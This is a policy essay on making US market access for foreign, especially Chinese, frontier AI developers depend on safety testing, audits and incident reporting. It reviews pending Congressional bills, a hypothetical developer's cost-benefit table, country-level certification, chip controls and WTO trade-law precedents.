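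Incident reporting could also follow the bill. A developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model, and 24 hours if the incident threatens someone's life. Finally, an auditor would check how well the developer protects its weights. For an open model, this protection matters only until the developer publishes the weights, so testing has to happen before then.

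### Who checks, and what the government withholds

In its review of a blueprint for frontier AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that a requirement for government testing would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. It added that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to test, government testing could be quicker and more independent than a new private testing industry. But foreign developers have more reason than American ones to distrust a US government tester. Private testers could examine their unreleased models instead, and CAISI could repeat some of the tests after release.

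Private testers may go easy on the companies that pay them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by licensing "independent verification organizations". The Commerce Department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the organisation had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warn of two common failures in *AI Certification*. A company may earn a certificate without really changing its practice, or the certified practice may not achieve its purpose. The multiple-choice safety test that Zhipu reported is an example of the second problem.

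If a developer failed to comply, the U.S. government would first suspend its paid services and exclude it from public contracts. It could then stop American cloud companies from hosting the developer's new models. It would restrict access to chips and rented computing power last. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill would have put frontier models, chips and cloud services under one safety review office, so a single agency could plausibly control all three. General export controls already deny Chinese developers the best chips, so the government would have to offer them a licence as a reward for complying.

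The agency would give the developer a written list of failings. Once a tester confirmed that the developer had corrected them, the agency would have 30 days to restore access or publish its reasons for refusing. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires each emergency order against a dangerous model to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. The Entity List rules require neither. Italy and the United States restored access before OpenAI and Sandvine, respectively, had finished their changes, a problem that a year of follow-up reports would address.

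### One developer's choice

A hypothetical Chinese developer, Heron, sells a coding assistant to Americans and is about to release a new model. A licensed tester finds that, without its safeguards, the model gives substantial help with attacks on power stations. Heron can retrain the model to reduce that ability, or keep the weights private and offer it only through its own service, where Heron can refuse requests and close accounts.

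If Heron publishes the weights anyway, the agency suspends Heron's paid service and tells American cloud companies not to host the new model, though downloaded copies stay in use. Heron can regain access by passing the tests with its next model and waiting for the results before releasing it.

Whether Heron cooperates depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose its American sales earn $50 million a year after the cost of serving customers, and it plans three years ahead, so V is $150 million. Meeting the conditions costs $20 million a year, so C is $60 million. Heron expects a 90% chance of keeping access if it complies and a 10% chance if it does not. The table shows this case and four variations, in millions of dollars.

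| Heron's situation | V | r − n | Expected gain | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly through its own service | 150 | 0.8 | 120 | 60 | Complies |
| Also expects that a trade deal may restore access | 150 | 0.3 | 45 | 60 | Waits |
| Publishes open weights, and American hosts take most of the business | 15 | 0.8 | 12 | 60 | Refuses |
| Same, but could also rent American computing power worth 100 | 115 | 0.8 | 92 | 60 | Complies |
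| Same as the third case, but already meets most of the conditions for the EU | 15 | 0.8 | 12 | 10 | Complies |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate two possible ways to influence an open-weight developer with few American sales. The United States can offer it something besides customers, such as computing power, or allied governments can accept the same tests so that each extra market costs little to enter. The second way is safer, because extra computing power could help Heron build more dangerous models.

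### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and eleven colleagues proposed a different kind of conditional access in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they oversee AI developers. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries, and a country might have to adopt both restrictions to earn its own certificate.

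The proposal draws on existing arrangements in aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how governments enforce them, but individual states impose the penalties. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States but let existing flights continue. Mexico amended its aviation law, and the regulator restored the rating in September 2023.

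In shipping, the International Maritime Organization sets standards, and port officials can detain foreign ships that do not meet them. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks treat those countries with more caution. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that being on the less severe "grey list" reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

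Certifying countries would put pressure on a developer's national regulator, which can inspect the developer by entering its offices and questioning its staff. A foreign agency can rarely do this. The national regulator can also restrict all of its country's companies at once, as Israel did with its spyware firms.

A careful developer in an uncertified country would lose access because of its government's failings. It could not earn access through its own conduct, so it would have less reason to be careful. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods depended on AI, since a factory might have used a model to design a part or schedule a shift. A narrower ban on AI services would be easier to enforce.

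Getting experts and governments to agree is the greater obstacle. Aviation standards draw on decades of crash investigations, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities in AI. China and the United States would both have to let outsiders judge their regulators, or the organisation would begin by excluding one of the two countries that matter most. Trager and colleagues also limit their proposal to civilian AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a dangerous project into a military programme.

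### The American bills

Three main bills on frontier AI are pending in the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the clearest on whether that power would extend to foreign developers.

The July text applies to any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model. It does not exempt companies based abroad, so a Chinese company that sells to Americans would appear to be covered. Open release also counts as deployment, because the bill's definition includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

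The thresholds would probably still exclude many Chinese models. A developer must publish a framework and pay for an annual audit only if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. Zhipu meets the revenue threshold, with about $160 million from 2023 to 2025, but GLM-4.5 falls far below the computing threshold.

Fines of up to $1 million a day would have little effect on a company with no American assets. The emergency orders could be more effective because they would also bind anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with the developer, and they would normally cover modified versions of the model. This might let the government stop an American cloud company from hosting a dangerous Chinese model, though a court would have to decide whether a host that only downloaded the model was acting in concert with its developer.

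Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues call her version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before an advanced model is released. Its effect on foreign companies would depend on who has to apply for approval and whether posting a model's weights on a website abroad counts as a release.

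The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors did not mention foreign developers when they announced the outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which China would be very unlikely to permit at a company in Hangzhou. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. That limit would hinder a foreign company trying to catch up with American ones far more than having to publish a framework would.

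None of the three is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse unless a sponsor reintroduces it.

Two other Senate bills show the difference between conditional access and exclusion. A 2025 bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model, even as open source, unless they took part in Energy Department testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* puts the penalty at at least $1 million a day. Hawley also proposed S.321, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as a flat ban on importing AI technology developed in China. A Chinese developer could comply with the first bill by submitting to tests, but it could not escape the import ban by changing its conduct.

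The Trump administration already reviews new models before release, but it hasn't published the terms, so foreign developers can't plan to meet them. In August, five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" for judging a model's security risk (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In October, Conner noted that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

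### Revenue, subsidies and chips

A developer that earns almost nothing in the United States could ignore the conditions for access even if officials published them. DeepSeek kept growing elsewhere after Italy banned it. But access to the US market may matter more as Chinese companies try to earn more abroad. In their report on Chinese models, House chairmen found that developers have begun to charge for what they first gave away (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The more American customers pay these developers, the more revenue US officials could cut off by denying access.

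Officials can't wait too long, however, because a government may hesitate to cut off a product that its own companies depend on. The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about it in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

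Governments can also protect a developer from losses, as Chinese cities did when they invested in Zhipu. This money does not replace foreign users, though, and the chairmen argue that China promotes open models to make other countries dependent on them. If the chairmen are right, Beijing has a reason to let its developers pass foreign safety tests. But it could also forbid them to cooperate, in which case no offer to a company would be enough.

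Legal access to American chips becomes less valuable as Huawei's chips improve, and it is worth little to a company that can get American chips illegally. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, he said he had not known about it. The US government has to close such routes before it can demand much in return for legal access.

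The Commerce Department's November rule is a step in that direction. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Even if officials enforce the rule well, the computing power that would persuade a developer to accept tests would also help it train a stronger model. Renting out computing power for a limited period is less risky than selling chips because the supplier can end the rental.

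### Practices that outsiders can't observe

A developer could pass every public test and still hide dangerous work, such as its staff's use of an unreleased model. Tests of the released model have limits too. The House chairmen warn that the behaviour and security of Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

The best safeguard against misleading policies is to tie the largest rewards to things that testers can check. A government could grant access to customers in return for test results and incident reports, but require on-site audits before it licensed chips. Auditors would interview staff and examine security records, and could compare their findings with the developer's published framework. A determined company could still deceive them, but it would have to falsify records and coach employees, which is harder and riskier than publishing a misleading policy.

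Conditional access works least well for models used internally. A developer may run a dangerous model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Control over market access gives a foreign government little influence over a model that the company does not plan to sell.

### Trade deals, national security and retaliation

A developer may also expect politicians to bargain the restriction away, which raises n. The Trump administration held back DeepSeek's listing during talks with Beijing. Putting the conditions into law would make such bargaining harder, as would a requirement to publish test results before restoring access. But even a law is not a reliable commitment. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while he sought a deal.

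Some objections to Chinese developers, such as those based on their duties under Chinese law, have nothing to do with safety practices. A government could keep its own computers and critical infrastructure closed to Chinese models and still admit tested models to the rest of the economy. The House chairmen's proposed ban would not prevent this arrangement.

Military ties fall between conduct and origin. The chairmen's report has an annex on Zhipu and the cyberspace force of China's army. A company could in principle give up military contracts, though not its nationality, but American officials would struggle to confirm that it had. No safety test will satisfy officials who worry mainly about economic dependence on China, and a developer that recognises this will not pay for the tests.

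Retaliation, such as China's restrictions on rare earths, could harm the United States more than any one developer's reform would help it. A government that applies the same conditions to its own companies gives other countries less reason to retaliate, though China may not care about the difference. Starting with modest conditions that wouldn't force a developer to reveal its technology, such as published frameworks and incident reports, would also reduce the risk.

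### Allies that stay out

If other large markets accept untested models, a developer can give up the United States and sell there. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI, so they have plenty of other markets. Shared rules between countries would also matter because a dangerous model can do harm from anywhere. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, makes this argument against relying on domestic US limits alone in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

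Allies don't yet agree on which models to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these jurisdictions address similar subjects and use the same few international documents, but differ in almost everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea do so using both a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold.

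Governments could still recognise each other's tests without adopting the same law. The EU and South Korea would be natural first partners for the United States, because each already has a way to identify the largest models. Heron's last scenario shows why mutual recognition could work, since a developer that has paid for one set of tests needs little extra reason to use the results elsewhere. Mutual recognition would not help with a developer that stays out of all three markets.

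### Losing contact with the developer

Excluding a developer can also end useful contact with it, as when MIT ended its partnership with iFlytek. Engineers who no longer meet foreign colleagues may learn less about safety methods, and foreign governments may take longer to hear about accidents.

Conditional access should do less damage than a blacklist because it requires a developer to keep reporting. The risk returns if the developer fails to meet the conditions and loses access. The government could limit that risk by exempting safety research, testing and incident reports from every restriction, so that a suspended company could still share a warning or ask for help. Officials would have to state these exemptions plainly to reassure cautious banks and universities, and might also have to approve some joint projects themselves.

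### Protectionism and trade law

Safety conditions can also serve as an excuse to protect local companies, and American politicians have given people reason to suspect this. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Testing can also favour rich companies unintentionally, because a fixed cost of $20 million matters less to OpenAI than to a small developer in India.

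World Trade Organization (WTO) rules offer some guidance on telling a safety rule from protectionism. A paid AI service probably falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services. If a country has promised to open that part of its market, it must generally treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own. It can make exceptions to protect public order or human life, but only if they are necessary and not disguised restrictions on trade.

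The United States lost on this point after Antigua challenged its ban on online gambling from abroad. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the same ban to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. A rule that required testing for DeepSeek's models but not for similar American models would have the same weakness.

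A dispute over shrimp is an even closer precedent for certifying countries. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body objected to how the United States applied the ban, partly because it demanded essentially the same programme from every country and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then accepted other programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure. An AI rule would be easier to defend legally if it accepted equivalent tests from China or Europe.

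Governments can also invoke national security, and the United States maintains that each country may judge for itself when to do so. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia disagreed, holding that panels can review whether an emergency in international relations exists. The ruling has little practical force against the United States because a losing country can block a decision by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019.

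Public contracts raise fewer legal problems. The WTO's procurement agreement binds only the governments that have joined it, and China has not. Developers in allied countries have more protection, including limits on what testers may see. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each country from demanding a company's source code as a condition of sale, but lets a regulator require it for a specific inspection. U.S. regulators testing a Canadian developer's model would therefore have to rely on that exception or assess the model without seeing the code.
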